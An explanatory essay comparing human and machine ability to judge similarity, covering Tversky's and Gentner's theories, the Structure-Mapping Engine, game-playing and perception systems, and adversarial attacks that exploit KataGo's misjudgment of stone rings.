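# Are people still better than AI at comparing complex things, and will AI surpass them in every respect within a century?

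## What it means to compare complex things, and how people do it

A common claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that people are still better than machines at seeing how complex things resemble each other and how they differ, but that AI will surpass people in every respect within a century. People kept making this claim after machines had won at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* A complex thing here means one with many parts whose links to each other matter. We can compare the weights of two stones with a scale, but no such instrument exists for comparing two lawsuits or two companies, which differ in who did what to whom and in what led to what.

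The two parts of the claim need separate tests. Researchers can already test whether people are still better than AI by giving both the same comparisons and scoring the results. The answer may well depend on the task, and on whether "people" means average adults or specialists. Nobody can test whether AI will surpass people in every respect within a century until the century is over. Assessing that prediction now requires deciding what "every respect" covers, then looking at how fast AI is improving and how far to trust the people who forecast its progress.

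The answer to one part of the question doesn't settle the other. If machines already compare complex things better than people do, the answer to the first part is no, but the second is still open because AI might fail to surpass people at something else. If people are still better today, they could lose that advantage within the century.

Most of the machines at issue today are language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A vision-language model also takes images as input. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

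The psychologist Keith Holyoak has suggested where people might still have an edge, and surveyed experts have estimated when AI might surpass people in every respect. Both are hard to judge without some idea of what comparing involves. Psychologists have two well-developed theories of it, one from 1977 and one from 1983, which disagree on a basic point.

### Attributes, relations and two kinds of similarity

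Two dogs fight over a bone, and a third dog takes it while they fight. Two firms weaken each other competing for a market, and a rival gains. Most people see at once that these are in some sense the same story, although dogs and firms are very different things.

The vocabulary for describing what things have in common comes largely from the psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). An attribute is a property of one thing, such as a dog being furry or a firm being profitable. A relation links two or more things, such as one dog fighting another or one firm being larger than another. In Gentner's notation, LARGE(x) is an attribute because it has one slot, and COLLIDE(x, y) is a relation because it has two. Relations can also link whole statements, and Gentner calls these higher-order. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x collided with y and made y strike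 z.

Attributes and relations are harder to separate than the notation suggests. "Large" means "larger than is usual for its kind", since a large mouse is smaller than a small star, so one could argue that many attributes are actually relations. Gentner answers that the theory describes how people represent a situation, not every way it could logically be represented. People store a relation if the sun is larger than a planet in the same scene, and an attribute if the sun is only large for a star.

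Two things have surface similarity when their attributes or wording are alike, and structural similarity when their patterns of relations are alike, whatever the related things look like. A comparison based on structural similarity is an analogy. The following cases are each compared with the dog fight and classified using Gentner's distinctions.

| Kind of comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Compared with the dog fight |
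|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Two cats fight over a fish and a third cat takes it |
| Analogy | Few | Many | Two firms weaken each other and a rival gains |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | Three dogs sleep around a bone |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | A bowl of soup cools on a table |

Gentner describes one further kind of comparison, abstraction, in which one side is a general pattern with nothing concrete in it, such as "when two contend, a third gains". She places analogy and literal similarity on a continuum. If wolves replace the firms, for example, the attributes begin to match as well as the relations.

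### Similarity as a count of features

The older theory does not treat relations separately. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Amos Tversky argued against modelling things as points in a space and their dissimilarity as the distance between them. Human judgments of similarity break two rules that distances obey. Distance is the same in both directions, but 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two points that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other, but Jamaica is similar to Cuba (its neighbour) and Cuba was similar to Russia (its political ally), while Jamaica and Russia have little in common.

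Tversky proposed to treat each thing as a set of features and to weigh what two sets share against what they do not. He called this the contrast model:

s(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here s(a, b) is the similarity of a to b, and A and B are their sets of features. A∩B contains the features a and b share, A−B the features only a has, and B−A the features only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more.

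For example, suppose every feature counts for 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. The dog fight has six features: three parties, animals, four-legged, furry, a bone, awake. Three dogs sleeping around a bone share the first five but are asleep instead of awake. The similarity of the fight to the sleeping dogs is then 5 − 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 4.

The weights also explain the judgments about Korea and China. Tversky held that people attend more to the thing they are asking about than to the thing they compare it with, so α is larger than β. Suppose a student knows three features of one country and eight of another, including the same three. The similarity of the lesser-known country to the better-known one is 3 − 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. In the other direction it is 3 − 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 0 = 0.

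The model describes ordinary judgments well. Tversky asked one group to rate the similarity of every pair among twelve vehicles and another group to list each vehicle's features. Simple counts of shared and unshared features correlated with the ratings at 0.72. When he also took into account how many people had named each feature, the correlation rose to 0.87.

The model also led him to an apparently contradictory result. He asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and 67% chose the Germanies. He asked another group which pair was more different, and 70% also chose the Germanies. He argued that people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. The students knew a great deal about the Germanies, so they could think of more shared features and more differences for that pair.

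In another of his experiments, students had to say which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Changing the third option changed which groupings came to mind (Norway goes with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary), and the judgments followed the groupings. This matters when scoring a machine against human judgment, because people's answers sometimes depend on the other options they are given.

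The firms share only one feature on the list, "three parties", with the dog fight, and they have five features of their own, such as having staff and having customers. The formula therefore gives them a score of 1 − 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = −4, against 4 for the sleeping dogs. By this count the sleeping dogs resemble the fight far more than the firms do, even though most people see the likeness between the firms and the fight at once.

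A defender of Tversky can reply that he allowed features to draw on anything people know about an object, including its relations to other objects. The defender can then add two features to both the dog fight and the firms, "two rivals weaken each other" and "an outsider gains", and count each as 5 because they are so striking. The firms now score 11 − 3 − 2 = 6 and the sleeping dogs drop to 5 − 6.6 − 0.4 = −2, which reverses the order, as it should.

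But whoever wrote "an outsider gains" on both lists had already seen the analogy, and the formula only added up the features. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky, argues more generally that people pick out features by judging similarity, so nobody can fix the list in advance and then derive similarity from it. Plainer labels, such as "fighting" and "taking", create another problem. A scene in which two dogs fight and the winner takes the bone while a third looks on has exactly the same list as the original scene, because a bare list of labels can't record who does the taking.

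### Similarity as matching structure

Gentner's theory starts from this failure. She gives the example of comparing a battery to a reservoir. Both tend to be cylindrical, and they differ in size, but neither fact affects the comparison. It works because both store potential energy and release it to drive something. The same holds in arithmetic. The number 3 arguably has more in common with 2 than with 200, yet nobody thinks "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is a better analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", because only the relation between the numbers in each pair counts.

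In Gentner's theory, people understand an analogy by carrying knowledge from a familiar situation, the base, to another, the target. They match the objects in the two situations, ignore the objects' attributes, and try to keep the relations between them. They cannot keep every relation, so Gentner proposes the systematicity principle, which states that a relation is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a connected system of relations than if it stands alone.

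Her example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people apply only the first relation to the nucleus and the electron. Unlike heat, mass belongs to a system that includes distance, attraction and revolution, in which a change in one changes the others. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it.

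In the dog fight, the fight and the third dog's gain belong together because the fight made the gain possible. One of the fighters is also bigger than the third dog, but that fact isn't connected to the others, so it is not part of the comparison.

Gentner rejected the simpler proposal that people prefer causal relations, partly because some good analogies have nothing to do with causes, and partly because she wanted a rule that depends only on the form of the descriptions. A preference for depth and connection will usually select causal knowledge anyway, because causal knowledge usually has deeper nesting of statements inside statements.

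The early evidence fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Gentner had people write out what they took comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean, and had other people classify each statement as an attribute or a relation. Most of the statements were relations. This was not true when the same writers simply described objects, so they did not favor relations in general. They also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most relational information, but this correlation doesn't show how people arrive at their interpretations.

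Gentner and Markman (1997) later extended the theory well beyond analogies, arguing that people go through the same process when they judge plain similarity, such as how alike two cars are. In this process, which they call structural alignment, people pair the parts of one situation with the parts of another so that the relations between the parts correspond. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that comparing two shapes by eye is much quicker than working through an analogy in a debate, but argue that the same main constraints apply to both.

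### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Gentner's rules depend only on form, so a computer can follow them. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program, usually called SME, that does so. The paper divides analogy into three stages: finding a suitable base in memory, mapping it onto the target, and judging whether the result is true and useful. SME performs the mapping and scores the match on its structure. It leaves the search of memory to other programs, and people find that stage hard too. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports that people often fail to think of a relevant case even when they demonstrably remember it, though she adds that researchers later disputed some of the early generalizations.

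SME takes two descriptions as input. Here is a simple pair for the dogs and the firms:

```
Dogs (base)                        Firms (target)

CONTEST(dog1, dog2, bone)          CONTEST(firm1, firm2, market)
GAIN(dog3, bone)                   GAIN(firm3, market)
CAUSE[CONTEST(...), GAIN(...)]
BIGGER(dog1, dog3)                 BIGGER(firm3, firm1)
FURRY(dog1)                        PROFITABLE(firm1)
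```

The firms have no CAUSE line, as if an analyst knew about the struggle between the two firms and about the rival's growth but had not connected them. The example below works through the procedure by hand, without the program's numerical weights.

The program first looks for local matches, meaning pairs of single items that might correspond. Relations can match only if they have the same name, so CONTEST pairs with CONTEST, GAIN with GAIN and BIGGER with BIGGER. Each match then gives candidate pairings for the objects in its slots. CONTEST pairs dog1 with firm1, dog2 with firm2, and the bone with the market. GAIN pairs dog3 with firm3, and again the bone with the market. BIGGER pairs dog1 with firm3 and dog3 with firm1. CAUSE has no match, and neither do the attributes, which under the program's rules for analogy can match only as part of a larger structure. At this point dog1 has two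 partners, firm1 and firm3, and the program keeps both. This first pass ignores structure altogether and typically produces matches that contradict each other, as *Defining Structural Similarity* (Gentner and Markman, 2005) explains.

The program then checks the matches for consistency using two rules. Each item may have only one partner, and if two relations match, the items in their corresponding slots must match too. For each local match, the program works out which others can never accompany it. The BIGGER match conflicts with the CONTEST match because BIGGER pairs dog1 with firm3 and CONTEST pairs dog1 with firm1. BIGGER also conflicts with GAIN because they require different partners for dog3.

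Then the program merges what is left into the largest collections that contain no conflict. CONTEST and GAIN begin as separate fragments. In the dogs' description both sit under the same CAUSE statement, and their pairings agree, so the program joins them. BIGGER can join neither. Two global mappings come out:

- dog1 with firm1, dog2 with firm2, dog3 with firm3 and the bone with the market, which preserves CONTEST and GAIN
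- dog1 with firm3 and dog3 with firm1, which preserves BIGGER

From each global mapping, the program derives candidate inferences, which are statements that hold in the base and have no counterpart yet in the target. The first mapping yields one. The dogs' CAUSE statement connects two things that now have partners among the firms, so the program copies it with the names replaced and infers that the contest between firm1 and firm2 caused firm3's gain. SME has no information about business, so it cannot check this guess, and firm3 may simply have had a better product. Still, the guess gives the analyst a new hypothesis, which is what a person would want from the analogy.

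Finally, the program attaches evidence to each local match and combines it into a score for each mapping, favouring larger connected structures. The first mapping gets the highest score.

Falkenhainer and colleagues compare water flowing from a beaker to a vial with heat flowing from hot coffee to an ice cube. When the rules also let attributes match, the program finds fourteen local matches. Some are misleading. Water pairs with coffee because both are liquids, and the width of the beaker pairs with the temperature of the coffee because both are greater than something else. The best mapping pairs water with heat and pressure with temperature, as a physics teacher would.

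By 1989, SME had handled more than 40 examples, which is impressive, but it was matching structures that people had laid out for it. It matched the dogs with the firms because somebody had already written CONTEST in both descriptions. If one had used FIGHT and the other UNDERCUT, the first step would have found nothing to pair there. Recognizing that a dog fight and a price war are both contests is a good part of seeing the analogy, and a person had done that for the program. If people had an advantage over such a program, it lay in producing the descriptions, thinking of the dogs when the subject was firms, and judging whether the inference was worth anything.

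### Why differences depend on similarities

Structural alignment also affects which differences people notice. Once the dogs are matched with the firms and the bone with the market, it is easy to see that a bone feeds one dog once while a market keeps bringing in revenue, and that dogs fight with teeth while firms compete on price. Psychologists call these alignable differences because each is between two corresponding parts. Firms also file tax returns and dogs do not, but this difference is nonalignable because nothing in the dog fight corresponds to a tax return, and few people would think to mention it.

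If people find differences between things by aligning them, they should find differences more easily when the things are similar. This goes against common sense, since a kitten differs from a newspaper in almost every way and from a cat in very few. Gentner and Markman tested this prediction in *Structural Alignment in Comparison* (1994). They gave 32 students a sheet of 40 word pairs and five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could, and advised them to do the easy ones first. Half the pairs were similar, such as hotel and motel, and half were not. Both kinds were built from the same 80 words, so "kitten" appeared with "cat" on one version of the sheet and with "newspaper" on the other.

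On average, the students named a difference for 11.44 of the 20 similar pairs and 5.88 of the 20 dissimilar pairs. Almost all of the gap came from alignable differences, which they named for 8.97 similar pairs and 3.88 dissimilar ones. For nonalignable differences, the figures were 2.47 and 2.00, too close to count as a real gap.

Gentner and Markman repeated the experiment to rule out the possibility that the similar pairs had merely caught students' attention. This time, half of the 48 students saw only similar pairs and half saw only dissimilar ones. The effect was smaller but still present, at 18.42 similar pairs against 13.79 dissimilar ones. The kinds of answers also differed. In the first experiment, 42% of the answers for dissimilar pairs were about what the things are for. For similar pairs, the students also named parts, size, location, power source, age and temperature.

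"Easier" here means that one difference comes to mind more readily under time pressure, which is what the 1994 experiment tested. In an earlier study by the same two psychologists, people who listed differences for a pair produced about as many in total for dissimilar pairs as for similar ones. The 1994 scoring also depended partly on wording, since a sentence with an explicit comparison ("a hotel is more expensive than a motel") counted as alignable. That could blur the split between the two kinds of difference, but it cannot explain the gap in the totals. The experiment also does not refute Tversky outright. Gentner and Markman note that his model allows the opposite prediction, more differences for dissimilar pairs, but does not require it.

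The finding matters for the claim about AI because it shows that noticing differences depends partly on noticing similarities. Someone who misses how two cases correspond will also miss the differences that depend on that correspondence, and will be left with differences like the tax returns. A machine therefore shows very little by listing many differences between two unrelated things. Asking it how two cases that share most of their structure differ is a better test.

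Alignment can also skew a comparison, because differences that line up are easy to use, and people rely on them even when a difference that does not line up may carry as much information. Gentner and Markman describe an older experiment in which people compared pairs of students by their test scores. The two students in each pair had taken one test in common, and each had also taken a test that the other had not. The judges consistently gave more weight to the test in common.

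### How much people can hold together

People can also relate only a limited number of things at one time. In a University of Queensland news release (1998), the psychologist Graeme Halford put the limit at about four variables in parallel. He said that people who are overloaded in this way typically have all the knowledge and skill they need, but struggle because they have to bring so much of it together in a single decision.

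*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford et al., 2005) tested how many variables people can consider at once, using graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. If fertilizer helps a crop only in wet soil, the interaction is two-way. If it helps in wet soil only for one variety of wheat, the interaction is three-way, and if all this holds only in spring, it is four-way. Such problems suit the test because a reader cannot solve them piece by piece and has to keep all the variables in mind together. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance.

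By a rough count, the story of the dogs has four variables: two fighters, an outsider and a prize. It does not feel difficult, but if there were a fourth dog, allied with the first and afraid of the third, most readers would want to write the relationships down.

The limit applies to what people must consider at once, and they can compare much more than that over an afternoon. People compare two companies in steps, taking the finances first, then the management, then the market, and keeping a summary of each. This works as long as the parts are fairly independent, but when they interact, the summaries can leave out what matters. The University of Queensland (2005), reporting the experiments, also warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves out some aspects, and so make the wrong decision. The danger is greatest under time pressure and when circumstances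 combine in unusual ways.

SME has no such limit. It would compare two descriptions with nine interacting parts each by following the same steps it uses for three dogs and a bone, but with more matches to check. When there are many relations and they are already written down, the machine seems to have had the advantage for decades.

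## How machines won at chess, Go, Jeopardy! and perception

SME never made headlines, unlike the machines that played board games, answered quiz questions and labelled pictures. The chess computer Deep Blue compared almost nothing, but the systems that followed all depended on some measure of similarity between new cases and old ones. People often take these machines' wins as proof that computers calculate while people see similarities, which is fair for Deep Blue but much less so for the later systems.

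### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in 1996. It won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match.

Deep Blue looked ahead from the position on the board, generating its own legal moves, Kasparov's possible replies, its answers to those, and so on. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second. It could not follow every line to the end of the game, so at some depth it stopped and scored the position with an evaluation function. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose the best move for itself. If a move allows two replies, which lead to scores of +0.5 and +0.3 for the computer, the opponent will pick the second, so the move is worth +0.3. If the first reply to another move already leads to −1, Deep Blue can drop that move without looking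 at the other replies, because the opponent can hold the computer to −1 or worse.

Deep Blue's evaluation function added up weighted features of the position. In a much simplified version, a pawn might count for 1, a knight for 3 and an open file for a rook for 0.3. A side that has given up a knight for three pawns and has an open file for its rook would score +0.3. The real function had about 8,000 features, and Deep Blue's engineers set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

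This is much the same arithmetic as in Tversky's contrast model, but Deep Blue applied it to one position at a time, not to a pair. It also used a database of about 700,000 master games to favour moves that strong players had chosen before, but only when exactly the same position had come up. Deep Blue won even though it couldn't recall a game with similar pawns but different pieces and borrow its plan, as a grandmaster might.

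### Jeopardy!

*Jeopardy!* contestants get clues on almost any subject, rather than choosing from a list of legal moves as in chess or Go. They race to the buzzer and lose money for wrong answers, so they also have to judge how sure they are. IBM's Watson played two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, on 14 January 2011, a month before the match aired. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that Watson beat them soundly. It scored $77,147 over two games, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

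*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes in detail how Watson collected many possible answers to a clue and then looked for evidence for each. It searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts for material related to the clue and extracted several hundred candidates. It gathered so many because it could not choose an answer missing from this list. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. A quick filter cut the list to roughly 100, and Watson then searched for passages that supported each remaining candidate and ran more than 50 scoring programs on them. A statistical model, trained on old questions with known answers, combined the scores into an estimate of how likely each candidate was to be right. Watson buzzed only if the highest estimate was high enough.

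Some of Watson's scorers measured surface similarity and others structural similarity. One of the paper's examples shows why Watson needed both. The clue is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and Watson has found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scorer counts the words the clue and the sentence share, and another looks for long matching stretches, such as the date. Neither can tell Ford from Nixon, since both names occur in the same sentence. A further scorer turns the clue and the sentence into graphs that record who did what to whom, and aligns the graphs. Nixon scores higher because the clue describes the person who received the pardon, and Nixon is in that position in the sentence.

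This is an easy case of structural alignment in Gentner's sense. The relation on both sides is pardoning, so the match is a literal similarity rather than an analogy. Watson did not have to work out the analogy between a presidential pardon and a bank writing off a debt.

Watson was also weak at handling relations. The clues drew on so many different relations that Watson could look up the answer in a database of them for fewer than 2% of clues, and Ferrucci and colleagues called detecting relations across broad subjects a major open area of research. Watson could win without solving that problem because no single method of scoring answers dominated. On the question of which country shares Chile's longest land border, for example, simple search favoured Bolivia, which had been in the news over a border dispute, but geographic evidence and better-matching passages put Argentina ahead.

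Watson sometimes made serious mistakes in weighing evidence. The last clue of the first game was in the category "U.S. Cities", but Watson answered Toronto. Category titles on the show are often puns or only loosely related to the answers, so there were good statistical reasons to give them little weight. Most people would have seen that this title was literal and ruled out a Canadian city.

The dollar totals are a poor measure of how much better Watson was at answering questions. Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues warned that so few games could not give a statistically meaningful result and that players' bets can distort their earnings. IBM and the show's producers had also agreed to exclude clues that include pictures or sound or that the host has to explain.

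### Pictures and speech

People wrote Deep Blue's features and Watson's scorers. The next systems reported to match humans were neural networks, which learn their own features from examples.

In the ImageNet competition, a program made five guesses at each photograph's label, choosing from 1,000 categories. Its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. A Microsoft team led by Kaiming He won in 2015 with an error of 3.57%, which people usually compare with a human error of 5.1%.

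The human figure comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. A second person, who had practised less, labelled 258 and got 12% wrong. Some of the difficulty came from the list of categories rather than from eyesight. The list included more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a person could recognise an object but forget that there was a label for it.

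The network did better than one well-prepared person, Karpathy, at choosing labels from a fixed list. That was an achievement, and most people would probably have done worse than he did. But "human-level perception" overstates the result, because the competition did not test whether the network could tell what was happening in a photograph or whether two objects in it were the same shape.

In speech recognition, the choice of human baseline changed the result. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity on two collections of recorded telephone calls. The next year, IBM published results for its own system and a new human baseline on the same collections.

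| | Calls between strangers | Calls between friends or relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system (2016) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Human transcribers, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system (2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Human transcribers, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |

To measure human accuracy, Microsoft had sent the recorded calls through its ordinary commercial transcription service, while IBM had several professionals transcribe them independently and reported the best result. IBM's system made fewer errors than Microsoft's but still more than IBM's human baseline, and many more on calls between friends or relatives. Later in 2017, Microsoft matched IBM's stricter baseline, a 5.1% error rate, on calls between strangers.

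Microsoft also compared the kinds of mistakes made by the system and the transcribers. They were very similar, except that the system often confused "uh-huh" with "uh". These sound alike, but "uh-huh" encourages the other person to go on, while "uh" signals that the speaker wants to continue.

### Go

Deep Blue's method did not work well for Go, where players have far more moves to choose from and nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function. DeepMind's AlphaGo replaced the handwritten parts with neural networks. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Lee was certainly among the five best players in the world at the time, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

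AlphaGo had a policy network, which took a board and gave each move a probability, and a value network, which took a board and estimated who would win. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves in some 30 million positions from human games, and then improved it through games against itself. A tree search used both networks to decide which lines to examine. At each step the search followed the move with the highest value of

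Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result so far of the lines that begin with move a, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, n(a) is how many times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries from a position. It has tried move A 79 times, with an average result of 0.55, and the policy network gives A a probability of 0.4. A's value is 0.55 + 0.4 × 10/80 = 0.60. It has tried move B 19 times, with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, so B's value is 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.65. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average, because it has tried B far less often. When it reaches a new position, it combines the value network's estimate with the result of a quick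 simulated game and updates the averages along that line. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators. DeepMind said that the policy network had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. A search can still arrive at such a move because the exploration bonus in the formula grows while the move remains untried. With the numbers above, the bonus for a move with that probability is only 0.001 after 100 tries, but 0.1 after a million.

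*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses AlphaGo's Move 37 to argue that programs trained by reward can create new knowledge, against the view that trained models only interpolate between their examples. That seems right for Go, since human players have learned from the move. But AlphaGo could test an unlikely idea by playing it out, and few subjects outside games and mathematics let a program test ideas so easily.

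AlphaGo's successors did not need human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from the rules and self-play, and AlphaZero did the same for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

### Similarity within a domain and across domains

These tasks all had fixed rules or labels, a score that showed who had done better, and plenty of practice material. ImageNet supplied over a million labelled photographs, decades of *Jeopardy!* had left a large stock of old clues, and a Go program can produce as many games as its owners can pay for. Comparing lawsuits offers much less of this. Nobody has a million pairs of lawsuits with agreed scores for how alike they are, and a lawyer who notices an unusual resemblance can't argue the same case repeatedly to see how often it wins.

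The machines may still have used similarity to win. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so almost every board in the middle of a serious game is new, and a network that had only stored its training games couldn't evaluate it. AlphaGo's network has to give similar estimates for boards that are alike in the ways that affect who wins. Engineers listed those ways for Deep Blue, but nobody did for AlphaGo. Similarly, an image network has to recognise a dog it has never seen before.

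These networks did not compare across domains. A chess player who takes up Go may notice that giving up a few stones for the initiative resembles sacrificing a pawn for faster development in a gambit. AlphaZero played both games superbly, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the Go network could not take a chess position as input. A language model can at least use one network to process text about gambits, sacrificed stones and lawsuits, so it is a much better candidate for this kind of comparison.

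### The ring that Go programs misjudge

Even within one domain, a network may group things differently from people, and this may not show in its results in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an example in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which a simple extra rule prevented. They then trained another adversary against a version of KataGo with that rule.

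The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, even though it plays poorly enough to lose to amateurs.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023)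 notes that such rings rarely occur in human games but that a player can reliably produce one on purpose.

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A group of stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to it. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Wu suggests that it learned to count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. In a row of three stones in open space, one end has 3 liberties, the middle stone adds 2 and the other end adds 3, for a correct total of 8. On a ring, however, the total comes back to where it began, and the stones add the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties left might count as having eight after two laps and twelve after three, and so seem safe when it is close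 to capture.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. In his tests, the misjudgment disappeared when he edited the board to break the ring, even if the stones inside it were still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without, and found a clear divergence in a few channels of one layer of the network. That one stone changes how the whole group connects. If Wu is right, KataGo treated a ring as if it were a chain. By his estimate, large rings that are vulnerable to capture arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training did little to correct the error.

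If a lack of examples were the only problem, practice should fix it. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after more training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a later version of this defence and two others, and trained new adversaries against each.

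| Defence | Games won by a new adversary | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, as of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences helped, but none removed the weakness. Another adversary, trained with under 5% of the computing power used to train the program from the nine rounds, beat that program in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096.

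The vision transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation, because a transformer can relate distant points directly, without having to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never have to learn about rings.

The nine rounds reveal more about comparison. In each round, 18% of the defender's training games were against the latest adversary, so it played against a great many rings. It learned to beat each adversary but then lost to the next, which used a ring of a different size, in a different place, or with different stones inside. For people, these variations are subtle and make the defence no harder. The defender seems to have learned each case separately, without learning what the cases had in common. This is an inference from how it played, however, and its network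 may contain a partial representation of a ring.

Unlike the frozen program, a grandmaster who had lost two large rings in a row would watch for the third. The attack is also simple enough that a person can easily teach novices to defend against it. The contest may still have been unfair to the machine, because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a grandmaster, and such practice might expose odd weaknesses in people too. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

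## Seeing parts and relations in pictures

The Structure-Mapping Engine could compare the dog fight with the firms only because people had written out who was contesting what and who gained. A photograph of a dog fight comes with no such description, so a program that starts from the photograph has to find the three dogs and the bone, and work out which dogs are fighting, before it can compare anything.

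Naming the objects doesn't provide this description. The networks that did well in the ImageNet competition gave each photograph a label, and "dog" fits three sleeping dogs as well as three fighting ones. Even a full list of the objects leaves out how they are related. If someone moves a cup from the left of the sink to the right, the list stays the same.

The easiest relation to test is sameness. People can tell almost at once whether two shapes are identical, even if they have never seen the shapes before and can't name them. This was hard for image-recognition programs for most of the 2010s.

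### Are these two shapes the same?

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems. In each problem, a hidden rule divides small black-and-white images of irregular outlines into two categories. One rule depends on whether the two shapes in an image are identical. Others depend on whether one shape is inside another, or whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. A computer draws the shapes at random, so memorizing them does not help.

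Twenty people tried all the problems. They saw one image at a time, guessed its category and learned whether they were right, and the earlier images stayed on the screen. To pass a problem, they had to get seven images in a row right within 35 images. They passed in 397 of 460 attempts, and saw about six images on average before they learned the rule.

Fleuret and colleagues gave the same problems to a standard learning program, which combined many crude measurements, such as the number of black pixels in a given rectangle. With ten examples of each category, it did no better than guessing on any problem. With 10,000 examples, its error rate fell below 10% on only 11 of the 23.

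Some of these successes had little to do with the rule. In one problem, a small shape lies inside a large one in the first category and outside it in the second. The black pixels are more spread out when the small shape is outside, and measuring that spread alone is enough to sort the images with an error rate of 9%. A program can therefore do well on this problem without representing whether one shape is inside the other.

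A different kind of program did better with few examples. In 2015, Kevin Ellis and colleagues showed that a program could solve some of the problems by searching for a short set of instructions that would produce the images, as *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (Lu, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) recounts. But other software had already handled much of the difficulty by turning the raw pixels of each image into a list of shapes, with their positions and sizes and which of them touched or contained each other.

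By 2018 the usual tool for images was the convolutional network, the kind KataGo used for Go. Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre trained such networks on all 23 problems for *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018). The networks learned rules about how shapes were arranged fairly easily, but struggled with rules about whether shapes were the same. After a more controlled test, the researchers concluded that the networks were solving same-different problems by rote memorization. Such networks had trouble judging whether two curves on a blank background were the same, even though they could pick out a flute in a cluttered photograph.

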